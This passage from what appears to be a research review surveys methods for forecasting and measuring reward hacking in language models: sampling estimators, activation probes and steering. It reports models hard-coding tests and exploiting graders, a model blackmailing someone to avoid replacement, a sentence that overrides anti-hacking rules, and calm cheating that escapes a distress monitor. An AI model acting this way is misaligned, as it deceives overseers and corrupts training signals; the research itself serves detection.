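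The flattening may be partly due to small samples. All the starting rates in this experiment are multiples of 1/640, which suggests that the researchers drew 640 responses and saw "Tuesday" once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. Two occurrences in 640 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.04% to 1.1%. A graded reading from activations could help most at rates this low, because counting occurrences gives such an imprecise estimate.

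Even a perfectly measured starting rate would leave much unexplained. In another experiment, Prime Intellect kept the model and the rewarded word ("silver") the same but changed how the visible task was scored. The word took over after 38 steps when a response earned task credit only if it passed every check, and after 77 steps when the task score was the average of seven checks.

Results for the same model can also differ greatly between environments. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that the 8B and 14B Qwen 3 models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to. In Wu and Tang's environment, where the model could overwrite its tests, Qwen3-8B ended up hacking 75% of the time. A single score for the model's general tendency to hack could not have predicted both outcomes.

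EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiments suggest a promising way to test readings of a model's activations. The group trained Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit, then tested them on 13 other kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, both models succeeded about 35% of the time. When it didn't, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems, and Qwen fewer than 5%. The models therefore differed much more in their tendency to exploit than in their ability. A good reading of their activations before fine-tuning should show which one would go on to use new kinds of exploit without being asked, but EleutherAI compared only their behaviour.

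The strongest existing forecast made before a run also uses behaviour. Deng and colleagues estimate how likely the starting model is to solve, hack or fail each exercise, then simulate how rewarded responses would change those probabilities across all the exercises. They fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it on eight training recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model. Its predictions of the median step at which hacking reached 50% were off by 11% on average, and its ranking of the recipes correlated at 0.85 with the actual ranking.

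One of the eight recipes had an error of exactly zero, probably because hacking never reached 50% and both the real and simulated onsets were set to the end of training. Excluding it, the average error is 13%, still about half the error from using five real runs of the same recipe.

Results from the simulator also indicate that a rare flaw can matter more than a common one. In a version of the task that showed the model some example tests, plainly wrong solutions that happened to pass those examples were fairly common at first. Clear hard-coding was much rarer, but it eventually took over. An activation reading might improve on a simple hack rate if it could distinguish these two kinds of response.

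### How to test a forecast

The missing experiment would compare many starting models that hack equally rarely. Researchers could make 20 copies of one model and train some on documents in which models hack, some on documents in which models never hack, and some on a few hacked examples. They could train the rest to hack, then train them on the gold reward until they mostly stopped. Starting with the same model would limit differences in coding ability, although the researchers would still need to measure them.

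Before any reinforcement learning, researchers would fix the activation direction, layer, tokens and method of combining scores, using a loophole that does not appear in the main experiment. They would score 1,000 honest answers from each copy of the model and publish the resulting ranking of the copies. Then they would train every copy several times with the same recipe and an exploitable grader.

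With 20 copies, the ranking would need a correlation of about 0.45 with the real order of onset to be better than chance at the usual 5% level, compared with about 0.74 for eight copies. Based on the average GPU time in Deng and colleagues' experiments, five runs of each of 20 copies would take about 1,300 GPU-hours for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 4,900 for a 4-billion-parameter one. Their dataset took about 9,000.

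The reading should predict onset better than the hack rate in an equally large sample. It would also help to know each copy's true starting rate. Deng and colleagues drew 1,024 responses to each of 992 exercises before training, or about a million, enough to measure even very rare hacks. If activations from 1,000 answers predicted onset as well as a million samples did, they could replace that sampling and take much less compute. If they predicted it better, they would contain information about later hacking that the starting hack rate does not.

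Some copies of the model should also train with a secure grader. A model that learns everything quickly will probably learn to hack quickly too, so a reading could predict hacking just by measuring learning speed. If the reading predicted progress with the secure grader equally well, it would not be specific to hacking.

A smaller test may soon be possible without new training. Deng and colleagues plan to release records of 325 runs, including the responses to each exercise at every step, and their starting models are already public. Anyone could record those models' activations on the exercises and check whether the activations predict which exercises the models hack first, and whether adding them to the simulator makes it more accurate. The results would need to be compared with those of a classifier given only the exercises. But the records cover only two starting models, too few to show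 whether activations can identify the model that is more inclined to hack.

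## Could better sampling find the same tendency without reading activations?

A test of $n$ responses that contains no hacks rules out only rates above about $3/n$, so ordinary sampling finds rare hacks slowly. Researchers have developed several faster methods. Some concentrate on the prompts most likely to produce the rare behaviour, and others make the behaviour artificially common and then correct the estimate to account for this.

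Even tiny rates are worth estimating because training can amplify them, as it did with the rarest rewarded word that Prime Intellect tested. Better estimates could also improve forecasts. Deng and colleagues' simulator assumes a small positive hack rate when a prompt's starting samples contain no hacks, and a measured rate could replace that assumption.

### Choosing where to sample

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, looked for unsafe answers to 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark. With five samples per prompt, Qwen 2.5 7B gave at least one unsafe answer to 771 prompts. With 150 samples per prompt, the number rose to 1,554, although the overall share of unsafe answers stayed at 7.5%.

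They then trained a classifier on the five-sample results to predict, from the prompts alone, which of the apparently safe prompts would fail later. The 10% of prompts it ranked riskiest contained 25% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 19% for Gemma 3n E4B, compared with 10% for a random choice. For Qwen, simply picking the prompts most similar to those that had already failed found 24%.

This approach needs some failures to learn from, so it can't help with a model that has not yet hacked on any prompt. Some of the hidden failures may also be labelling errors. One flagged answer in 150 was enough to count as a hidden failure, and the judge model agreed with a human on only 80% of the answers they both rated.

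### How importance sampling works

Importance sampling draws responses from a proposal, a source that hacks more often than the model under test. It then gives each hack a weight to correct for this. If the model would write response $y$ with probability $p(y)$ and the proposal would write it with probability $q(y)$, the estimated hack rate from $k$ responses is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\, h(y_i),$$

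where $h(y_i)$ is 1 for a hack and 0 otherwise. A hack that the proposal writes 100 times as often as the model counts as a hundredth of a hack.

Suppose a model starts one response in 10,000 by planning to get around the tests, and half of those responses end in a hack. Its hack rate is 1 in 20,000, so 1,000 ordinary samples have about a 95% chance of containing no hacks. Suppose a proposal starts 99% of its responses with such a plan and otherwise behaves like the model. About 495 of 1,000 responses from the proposal will be hacks, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.99. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.00005, which is the correct rate.

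The estimate is right on average as long as the proposal can produce every hack that the model can. But it will usually be too low if the proposal rarely produces the kind of hack that the model produces most often. Suppose the model also hacks by accident in one of every 1,000 responses that start normally, which raises its true hack rate to about 1 in 950. Only about 10 of the proposal's 1,000 responses start normally. About 99% of the time, none of those 10 is a hack, and the estimate stays near 1 in 20,000, which is 21 times too low. The other 1% of the time, a single accidental hack has a weight of about 100 and raises the estimate to 1 in 10. 1,000 ordinary samples would be more informative, since they would contain about one hack.

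### Using a direction to sample

One way to make a proposal distribution is to steer a copy of the model, so activations can also be used for sampling. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) added a direction for harmful behaviour to the residual stream of five models that normally refuse harmful requests. Steering too strongly produces responses that the original model would almost never write, which makes the estimate unreliable. So they mixed the steered copy's token probabilities with the original's, then switched to the original alone after the first few tokens. They chose the steering strength, the mixture and the switching point with an automatic search on a tenth of the requests.

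With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates mostly matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples. The method also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, and it saved the most samples where the behaviour was rarest. The comparison left out requests for which none of the 10,000 ordinary samples were harmful, so the smallest estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, are unconfirmed.

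An accurate estimate for one prompt may not hold for a paraphrase. Qwen2.5-7B's estimated rate was zero on one request and 14% on a reworded version. Angell and colleagues did not test reasoning models, agents or reward hacking. Researchers could apply the method to hacking by steering with Wu and Tang's shortcut direction, which needs no examples of hacking.

### Borrowing reasoning from a model that hacks

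EleutherAI used importance sampling on reward hacking itself, in the experiment where it fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on some kinds of exploit and tracked 10 others. Each test problem came with a hint that contained enough information to carry out its exploit. The proposal was a method that EleutherAI calls reasoning interpolation:

1. Fine-tune another copy of GPT-OSS-20B, the donor, on solutions that use the test exploits, with no reasoning between problem and solution.
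2. Let the donor reason before it answers. It still exploited about 34% of the problems, and its reasoning usually showed that it intended to.
3. Give the first few words of this reasoning to the model under test, let it continue, and check whether it hacks.
4. Weight each hack by how likely the model was to write those first words itself, relative to the donor.

The fine-tuning did not train the donor's reasoning directly, so EleutherAI hoped that this reasoning would still resemble what the original model might write, and it largely did. Early in training, openings of five words from the donor's reasoning led to an exploit 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Openings from a fine-tuned Qwen 3 8B led to an exploit 3.8% of the time, but the model under test was typically trillions of times less likely to write those than the donor's.

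The table compares the estimates with rates measured by ordinary sampling, which used 64 attempts per problem up to step 44 and three after that. The last two columns cover the four kinds of exploit that appeared last.

| Training step | Estimate, all exploits | Measured | Estimate, four late exploits | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹² | 0 |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0030 | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 |
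| 15 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0045 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| 25 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.011 | 8.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.0075 | 0.040 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.33 |

At step 1, the estimate was about 100,000 times too low. In a reinforcement learning run of 102,400 samples, the estimated hack rate of 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ would almost certainly produce no hacks, while the measured rate would produce about 30. The estimates were also very noisy, because the early ones depended on between one and ten successful exploits with very different weights. The estimate at step 76 was above 1, which is impossible for a probability. By the time the estimates were roughly right, ordinary sampling could find the hacks too.

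### Early hacks without exploit reasoning

The early estimates were too low for the same reason as in the numerical example. The borrowed openings introduced the idea of an exploit immediately, but most early hacks came from ordinary reasoning. At step 6, three of the four successful exploits examined contained no word such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass". Even at step 44, the first such word typically came 41% of the way through the reasoning. A word search can miss a plan phrased differently, but the size of the underestimates also suggests that the model had other ways of arriving at a hack.

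The method may therefore estimate deliberate hacking better than it estimates hacking overall. That could help someone who wants to measure a tendency rather than count accidents. But a flawed grader rewards accidental hacks as much as deliberate ones, so reinforcement learning could still amplify the accidental ones.

### Forecasting from the trend

The estimates were inaccurate, but their trend was informative. EleutherAI fitted a slope to the estimates from the first few checkpoints and used it to predict whether the model would later use each kind of exploit more than 10% of the time. Six of the 16 cases crossed that threshold. The AUC was 0.90 using checkpoints up to about step 6, and 1.00 using those up to about step 14. For the same two ranges, the AUCs were 0.63 and 0.82 with openings from the unrelated Qwen model, and 0.27 and 0.52 with openings written by Claude. Tracking the probability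 the model assigned to some example exploits was no better than guessing.

EleutherAI considers this test too easy. Eight of the ten negatives came from control training on unrelated data, so the test mainly required telling models trained on exploits from models that were not. The six positives and ten negatives form 60 pairs, and 48 of these compare the two kinds of training. A score that depended only on the kind of training would rank those 48 correctly and half of the other 12, for an AUC of 0.90.

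The AUC of 1.00 is slightly better evidence, because it also required ranking the two exploits that stayed rare in the exploit-trained model below the six that became common. A random ranking of the eight would do this one time in 28. The test exploits also resembled the training exploits in style and format, and EleutherAI had a donor that had already learned them. In a real reinforcement learning run, the model might find a loophole that nobody has made a donor for.

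The results don't show whether a slope fitted to ordinary samples would have predicted as well. It might have, since the overall measured rate rose tenfold between steps 1 and 6. But for the four late exploits, ordinary sampling found nothing before step 25, while the estimates were already well above their starting level at steps 6 and 15. This is the experiment's most promising result for detecting a latent tendency, though the estimate fell by a factor of about 800 between those two steps.

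### Estimating a probability without finding an example

Importance sampling has to produce at least one example of the rare behaviour. The Alignment Research Center has looked for ways around this. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) gave random inputs to small models with one, two or four layers and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction. They used about 4.3 billion samples to measure the true rates, which were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

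The importance sampling methods looked for inputs that made the target token more likely. Activation extrapolation instead fits a distribution to the model's activations or output scores on ordinary inputs and uses it to estimate how often the rare output would occur. Suppose an output requires two features in the activations, each present in 1% of samples. A thousand samples will usually contain none with both. But if we split each sample's activations into one part for each feature, then pair every first part with every second part, we get a million artificial activations, and about 100 of them will have both features. The estimated rate is then 1 in 10,000, which is correct if the two features are independent.

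Importance sampling did best, followed by a version of this recombination method called Quadratic Logit Decomposition. Both beat naive sampling, while a simpler form of extrapolation hardly did. Wu and Hilton still see a reason to work on extrapolation, since it could help estimate how often a model would show behaviour that is too hard to trigger on purpose. Similarly, a cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the function as random makes it easy to estimate how often that output would occur.

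In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, showed that the ranking depends on how the estimates are scored. For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $\hat p$, the 2024 comparison used the penalty

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1.$$

An estimate ten times too low receives a penalty of 6.7, one ten times too high receives 1.4, and an estimate of zero receives an infinite penalty. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite penalties by adjusting each method's estimates to fit the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Parulekar and Liu replaced the penalty with one that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

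They also introduced a new method that searches activation space in stages. If a tenth of samples reach the first level, a tenth of those reach the second, and so on, the chance of reaching the fourth level is 1 in 10,000. Each later stage starts from the samples that reached the previous level, so no stage has to find anything rarer than one in ten. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, this method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, it lost to Quadratic Logit Decomposition, whose estimates tend to be too high. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens.

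Someone checking for a latent hack would probably prefer a false alarm to a false zero, which favours methods that estimate from activations. But Parulekar and Liu used the same small models, random inputs and single-token outputs as the 2024 study. A reward hack is usually many tokens long, and recognising it may require running the code. Parulekar and Liu's method may also find activations that no text could produce.

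Searching in stages can also work on outputs alone. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used it to estimate how often models write extremely long or repetitive responses, with as few as 200 evaluations. Response length has natural intermediate levels, but for a hack that either works or doesn't, researchers would need to invent a measure of how close a response comes to hacking. The paper's estimates apply only to artificial prompts built from another model's token embeddings, not to ordinary use.

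### What each method needs to know in advance

| Method | Access needed | What researchers must know or have beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | Outputs | How to recognise a hack |
| Choosing risky prompts | Outputs | How to recognise a hack, and some prompts that have already led to one |
| Searching outputs in stages | Outputs | A measure of how close a response comes to hacking |
| Importance sampling with a steered copy | Weights | How to recognise a hack, and a direction that makes it more common |
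| Reasoning interpolation | Weights | How to recognise a hack, and solutions that use the exploit |
| Activation extrapolation | Activations | The exact output to look for |
| Linear probe | Activations | Labelled examples of hacking, or contrasting sentences about it |

Ordinary sampling has an advantage when nobody knows what the loophole is, because a gold measure can expose a hack however it works. Probes and most of the faster sampling methods require some idea of what to look for. Even the handful of positive examples that Tyagi and Heimersheim used is hard to get if the model has never hacked. The exploit questions that Beigi and colleagues used also need hacked solutions, though someone other than the model can write them.

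Nobody appears to have compared a probe for reward hacking with improved sampling on the same model using equal compute. Wu and Hilton came closest, giving each method the same number of model calls, but they tested activation extrapolation, which is not a probe for a behaviour, on a task that did not involve hacking.

The forecasting test described earlier, with copies of a model that hack equally rarely, could also compare reading activations with better sampling. Researchers could score each copy's honest answers along a shortcut direction, then use the same direction to steer the copy, draw the same number of responses, and estimate its hack rate by importance sampling. The responses used to tune the steering would have to be included in that method's total, while the probe could reuse responses that developers had already collected.

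## Does changing the direction change how often the model hacks?

A probe can show that activations along a direction correlate with hacking, but not that they contribute to it. To test whether they do, researchers can steer the model by changing its activations along that direction while it works, then count how often it hacks. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, for example, uses steering on simulated agents as an "intervention probe", not as a complete fix for hacking.

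Directions that predict a behaviour often have little influence on it. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) removed three directions that predicted when a model would give in and change its answer. Removing the best predictor lowered the rate of these changes by 4.8 percentage points. Removing the other two had no effect, although even the weakest predicted significantly better than chance. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), probes could predict which type of reasoning behaviour a model would show, but across 11,556 generations, adding a probe's direction changed the behaviour no more than adding random directions. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found no relationship between how far apart a vector's positive and negative examples lay and how well the vector steered.

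One reason may be that a fitted direction mixes components that affect the output with others that only accompany it. When *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) removed the components that had no effect, median steering improved by 29%, while accuracy at detecting the concept fell by only 3%.

### Adding, removing and capping

Let $v$ be a direction of length 1 that points towards hacking, and let $p = v^\top h$ be the projection of the activations $h$ onto it. Researchers can steer in three main ways:

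$$\text{add:}\quad h \leftarrow h + s\,v$$

$$\text{remove:}\quad h \leftarrow h - (v^\top h)\,v$$

$$\text{cap:}\quad h \leftarrow h - \max(0,\; p - \tau)\,v$$

Adding shifts the projection by the same amount $s$ at every token, and a negative $s$ shifts it away from hacking. Removing sets the projection to zero. Capping lowers the projection to the threshold $\tau$ wherever it exceeds $\tau$ and leaves the activations unchanged elsewhere. The table shows the effect on two tokens, with $s = -4$ and $\tau = 2$.

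| Original projection | After adding | After removing | After capping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| −3 | −7 | 0 | −3 |

Removing the direction moves the second token towards hacking. Zero is not necessarily neutral, so removal can have unwanted effects if honest work usually has a negative projection. Capping avoids this but requires a sensible threshold. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which introduced capping to keep models in their usual assistant character, based its threshold on the typical range of projections and had to intervene at several layers at once.

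### What to compare steering with

Any large change to the activations can disrupt a model, and a disrupted model may hack less because it can no longer write a working hack. The basic control is to steer by the same amount along a random direction, or along one fitted to shuffled labels. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) used both controls on four models and seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, and added control directions that disturbed the models' unrelated outputs as much as the real directions did. The real directions changed the target behaviours much more than any of the controls did.

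Comparing a steering vector only with random directions can make its effect look more specific than it is. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) steered two models towards particular tasks. In Qwen, the intended vector had a normalised effect of 0.54 and a random direction had 0.18, but three other structured directions reached 0.61 to 0.67. In Llama, the intended vector reached 0.82 and no comparison direction exceeded 0.09. For reward hacking, suitable comparisons would include directions for giving up or for finishing a task. When Beigi and colleagues removed the PRIME directions, they used directions for coding success as a comparison.

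Researchers also need to check whether steering reduces the model's general ability. Raj set a limit on how far accuracy could fall on three benchmarks, chose a steering strength within that limit, and tested it on new questions. With a limit of one percentage point, 37.5% of the interventions changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on the new questions, compared with 72.7% for a limit of three points. Some of the interventions that passed still damaged abilities that the benchmarks did not measure.

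### Steering Qwen away from hacking

Meek and colleagues tested their direction on Qwen3.5-27B using ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks with tests corrupted so that no honest solution can pass, for example by requiring two different outputs for the same input. They used 24 of their 42 transcripts with successful hacks to fit the direction and 8 to choose the layer and other settings.

They then had the model attempt 30 impossible tasks twice each, along with the original versions, which it could solve honestly. Ten of the impossible tasks had led to hacks in the earlier transcripts. Besides their main direction, they tried a vector optimised to lower the probability of sentences that commit to a hack and raise the probability of sentences that reject hacking.

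| Intervention | Hacked | Submitted honestly | Solved original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Cap at 0 | 10% | 67% | 75% |
| Cap at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Cap at −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Add −4 | 2% | 88% | 70% |
| Add −8 | 0% | 77% | 70% |
| Add optimised vector (16) | 0% | 92% | 82% |
| Written rules in the prompt, no steering | 2% | 78% | 77% |

Steering nearly eliminated hacking without a clear loss of ability. Each percentage comes from only 60 attempts, so the true hacking rate could be as high as about 5% even where no hacks were observed, and the drop in solved tasks from 75% to 70% could be chance. Written rules against hacking worked about as well as steering, but adding one sentence telling the model to ignore such rules undid most of their effect.

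Meek and colleagues steered Qwen's coding only away from hacking, and the full table of coding results has none for a random direction. So the experiment doesn't show that the direction can make Qwen hack more, and it doesn't rule out that the direction reduces hacking by making the model less persistent.

Meek and colleagues give some reason to suspect the latter. They suggest that the hack and decline vectors overlap because both partly reflect reaching a decision. To test this, they fitted another direction that distinguishes reasoning shortly before the model's next action from reasoning much earlier in the same turn. This direction had a cosine similarity of 0.63 with the part that the hack and decline vectors share, which supports their suggestion.

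Subtracting one vector from the other removed what they shared, but the final hacking direction still had a cosine similarity of −0.24 with the direction for approaching an action. Pushing Qwen away from hacking therefore also pushes it towards finishing, so it may sometimes submit a failing solution before it finds a hack. Its steady performance on the original tasks only partly rules this out, because a model that can find an honest solution is less likely to give up.

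Meek and colleagues had noticed peaks in the projection before hacks, so they also tested whether the model's last reasoning tokens before an action predicted whether the action would be a hacking edit to a file. The highest projection among those tokens was a better predictor than the average, which is one reason to cap the peaks instead of shifting every token. But they counted back from the edit, not from the first mention of the hack, so the peaks may come from reasoning in which the model was already planning the hack in words.

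### The same direction outside coding

Adding the direction also reduced hacking on tasks that did not involve code. On 309 natural-language prompts from School of Reward Hacks, a strength of −24 cut hacking from 42% to 28% without producing more garbled answers. On the coding tasks, a strength of −2 had been enough to cut it to 3%. An optimised vector adapted to the new prompts reduced hacking to 6%, but garbled answers rose from 4% to 11%.

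Meek and colleagues had Qwen write short stories while steering it towards or away from hacking. In each story, someone asks the main character a question, and answering honestly would leave the character worse off. Averaged over six story prompts, the character lied 33% of the time without steering and 56% with the strongest steering towards hacking. The strongest steering away from hacking lowered the average only to 27%, and it raised lying from 70% to 90% in a story about an exaggerated résumé.

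The direction may stand for something broader than reward hacking, such as trickery, since a character who lies about a broken stereo is not exploiting a grader. Meek and colleagues also used a method that translates directions into words. It linked the hacking end of the direction to "trick" and "disguised" and the other end to "confirm" and "correct".

### Steering only while the model processes the prompt

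During prefill, a language model processes the whole prompt before writing its first token. *Steering Away From Shortcuts*, a 2026 thesis from the University of California San Diego, tested whether subtracting a "cheating direction" from the activations at several layers at once, only during prefill, would reduce cheating on 103 ImpossibleBench tasks.

| Steering | Cheated | Solved legitimately |
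|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 23.3% |
| Prompt only | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| Prompt and response | 1.0% | 13.5% |

Steering on the prompt alone halved the cheating rate but also cut legitimate solutions by 46%, so it may have made the model worse at coding in general. If the model attempted each task once, cheating fell from only about eight tasks to four, which could easily be chance. Steering on the response as well reduced cheating much more than it reduced legitimate solutions, so its effect looks more specific to cheating.

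On the tasks where the model was most prone to cheat, the order was reversed. Steering on the prompt alone eliminated cheating, while steering throughout left a cheating rate of 6.3%. The legitimate solve rates were 31.3% and 50%, respectively. These percentages are all rounded multiples of 1/16, which suggests that the subset was tiny and that 6.3% may represent a single attempt.

The thesis suggests that the model mainly commits to cheating during prefill. The experiment doesn't establish this, because every token the model writes draws on stored activations from the prompt. Changing those activations affects the whole response, so it could prevent a hack that the model would otherwise have decided on much later.

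*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* provides better evidence that the prompt matters. Steering on the prompt gave a better combination of low hacking and high accuracy than steering on the response. Swapping prompt activations between models could also transfer hacking to a model or reduce it. Unlike activations altered by steering, the swapped ones came from a model's own processing of the prompt. In a separate experiment, ordinary training produced hack rates of up to 100%. Adding a penalty that kept the model's predictions on the prompt close to those of the original model held the rates below 3%.

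These results suggest that learning to hack changes how a model represents the task before it writes anything. But transferring a hack requires a model that already hacks, so the swaps don't show whether the change appears early enough to give a warning.

### Desperation and cheating

A direction can affect hacking even if it was derived from text unrelated to hacking. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) derived a vector for each of 171 emotions by recording Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations on short stories the model had written about characters experiencing those emotions.

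The researchers then gave the model coding tasks with requirements that it could not meet legitimately. One task was to sum a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. After a correct solution proved too slow, the model identified a mathematical property that all the test inputs shared and wrote a shortcut that worked only for lists with that property. Activation along the "desperate" vector rose after each failure, spiked when the model reasoned about cheating, and fell once the tests passed.

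Steering towards desperation increased reward hacking across a set of similar tasks, and steering towards calm reduced it. When the researchers steered away from calm, the model's output included outbursts in capital letters and open speculation about whether it was supposed to cheat. Steering towards desperation increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the reasoning read as composed and methodical. A monitor that looked for distress in the text would miss those cases. But because the researchers added the desperation vector, this doesn't show how often the vector is active when the model cheats calmly without steering.

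Changing a model's activations along a direction can change how often it hacks even if the model doesn't use that direction to encode that an action exploits the scoring. Steering with the desperation vector changes the hack rate, but there is little reason to think the vector represents hacking. It came from stories about characters' emotions, and steering with it also made an early version of the model more likely to blackmail someone to avoid replacement. Similarly, Wu and Tang reduced hacking by penalising the shortcut score, which shows that the score was useful but doesn't show exactly what it represents.

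To show that a direction represents hacking, researchers would need to find it active during many kinds of exploit, whether or not the model was under pressure, and inactive when the model is under the same pressure but stays honest. Steering along it should also change hacking more than it changes lying or blackmail. Meek and colleagues' direction separates hacking from declining to hack well, but its effect on the stories suggests it is not specific to hacking.

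A direction can help predict hacking without representing it. Anthropic proposes monitoring emotion vectors as an early warning of misbehaviour. But a model that keeps failing may strongly activate the desperation vector and never cheat. To compare two models' tendencies, a developer would also need to know how strongly desperation affects cheating in each model.

### Could the strength of the push measure a tendency?

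Suppose two models have not hacked in any sample so far, and a researcher pushes each one towards hacking until it hacks half the time. The model that needs the smaller push may be more inclined to hack, but the size of the push alone doesn't establish this.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer some theoretical support for this idea. They argue that steering shifts the log-odds of a behaviour in proportion to the strength of the push. If $p$ is now the hack rate and $s$ the strength,

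$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + a s,$$

where $b$ is the log-odds without steering and $a$ is the effect of each unit of steering. The researchers tested the formula, with an extra term for examples in the prompt, on how often Llama 3.1 8B gave yes-or-no answers that matched a persona such as a narcissist. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with held-out results.

If the log-odds of hacking also rose linearly with steering strength, researchers could use steering to estimate a hack rate too low to measure by counting. Suppose a model hacks 1% of the time at steering strength 1 and 10% of the time at strength 2. The log-odds are −4.6 and −2.2, so each unit of steering adds 2.4. Extending the line back to zero steering gives −7.0, or a hack rate of about 1 in 1,100. Researchers could estimate the 1% and 10% rates from a few thousand samples or fewer.

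But the push needed to reach a 50% hack rate is $-b/a$, which also depends on how strongly the model responds to steering. A model that hacks once in 10,000 responses without steering and gains 4 in log-odds per unit of push needs a push of 2.3. A model that hacks once in 100 responses but gains only 1 per unit needs 4.6, even though it is far more inclined to hack. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) separates baseline propensity ($b$) from steerability (the slope, $a$). To measure a latent tendency, researchers would need to estimate $b$ from several pushes instead of looking for the push at which hacking appears.

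Even then, the estimate assumes that the line stays straight down to rates nobody has measured. Averages can also hide large differences between prompts. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) cites earlier work in which standard steering vectors shifted behaviour the wrong way on 30–50% of inputs. Bigelow and colleagues found no clear effect of steering in some models, including a version of Phi-4-mini. In Wu and Tang's experiments, Phi-4-mini readily learned to hack. Steering towards deliberate hacking could also miss accidental hacks, as EleutherAI's importance sampling did.

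The hack rate could rise and then fall as steering gets stronger, because a strong enough push would leave the model unable to write working code. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved that the probability of most tokens follows this pattern in a simplified language model, and tests on eleven language models supported the theory. Anthropic similarly found that a moderate push towards anger made blackmail more common, but with a strong push the model revealed the secret to the whole company and lost its leverage.

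The numbers also need a common scale, because a push of 8 may be large in one model and small in another. Raj divides the size of the push by the typical size of the activations at that layer. Meek and colleagues compare a change $\delta$ with how much the activations normally vary, using

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_\Sigma = \sqrt{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the model's unsteered activations. A change counts as larger if it is in a direction in which the activations seldom vary.

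Strong enough steering may also make a model hack when it never would otherwise. Most capable models can recognise an exploit and write the code for it, and steering can make them inclined to do so, much as an instruction to cheat does. EleutherAI's fine-tuned Qwen 3 32B, for example, seldom used exploits unless the prompt asked for them. If steering has the same effect as asking, the result measures the model's ability to hack more than its tendency to do so.

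Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that almost no steered state exactly matches a state that any prompt could produce. The theorem also covers pushes too small to change a single word, so it doesn't mean that the resulting behaviour is always unnatural. The size of the push matters more, and in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, the vectors that worked were much larger than the natural changes in the models' activations.

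One precaution would be to keep the projection within the range it covers during the model's own honest work. A model that begins to hack after a push that small is more likely to hack unaided than one that hacks only when pushed far outside that range. Importance sampling, which Angell and colleagues combined with steering, deals with the problem more directly by giving almost no weight to hacks that occur only because of the push. Nobody appears to have tested whether either method can predict which models will start hacking during later training.

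## Does the direction track a disposition to hack or only talk about hacking?

A direction fitted to examples of hacking may fail to separate hacking from talk about hacking, even though a model can do either without the other. Suppose a response's activations had only two entries. The first is 1 if the response mentions hacking, and the second is 1 if the model commits to a hack. A researcher compares hacks in which the model discusses what it is doing, all at (1, 1), with honest solutions that never mention hacking, all at (0, 0). The difference of means is (1, 1), which gives the two entries equal weight.

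| Response | Activations | Score on (1, 1) | Score on (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack that the model discusses | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1 |
| Silent hack | (0, 1) | 0.71 | 1 |
| Refusal that discusses hacking | (1, 0) | 0.71 | 0 |
| Honest work that doesn't mention hacking | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The direction (1, 1) perfectly separates the two kinds of response used to fit it, so its AUC on similar data is 1, but it scores a refusal and a silent hack equally. If mentioning hacking changed the activations three times as much as committing to it, the direction would be (3, 1), and a refusal would score 2.85 while a silent hack would score only 0.32.

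The researcher can fix this by adding the two missing kinds of response. With equal numbers of all four kinds, the hack mean is (0.5, 1) and the honest mean is (0.5, 0). Their difference is (0, 1), which has no mention component.

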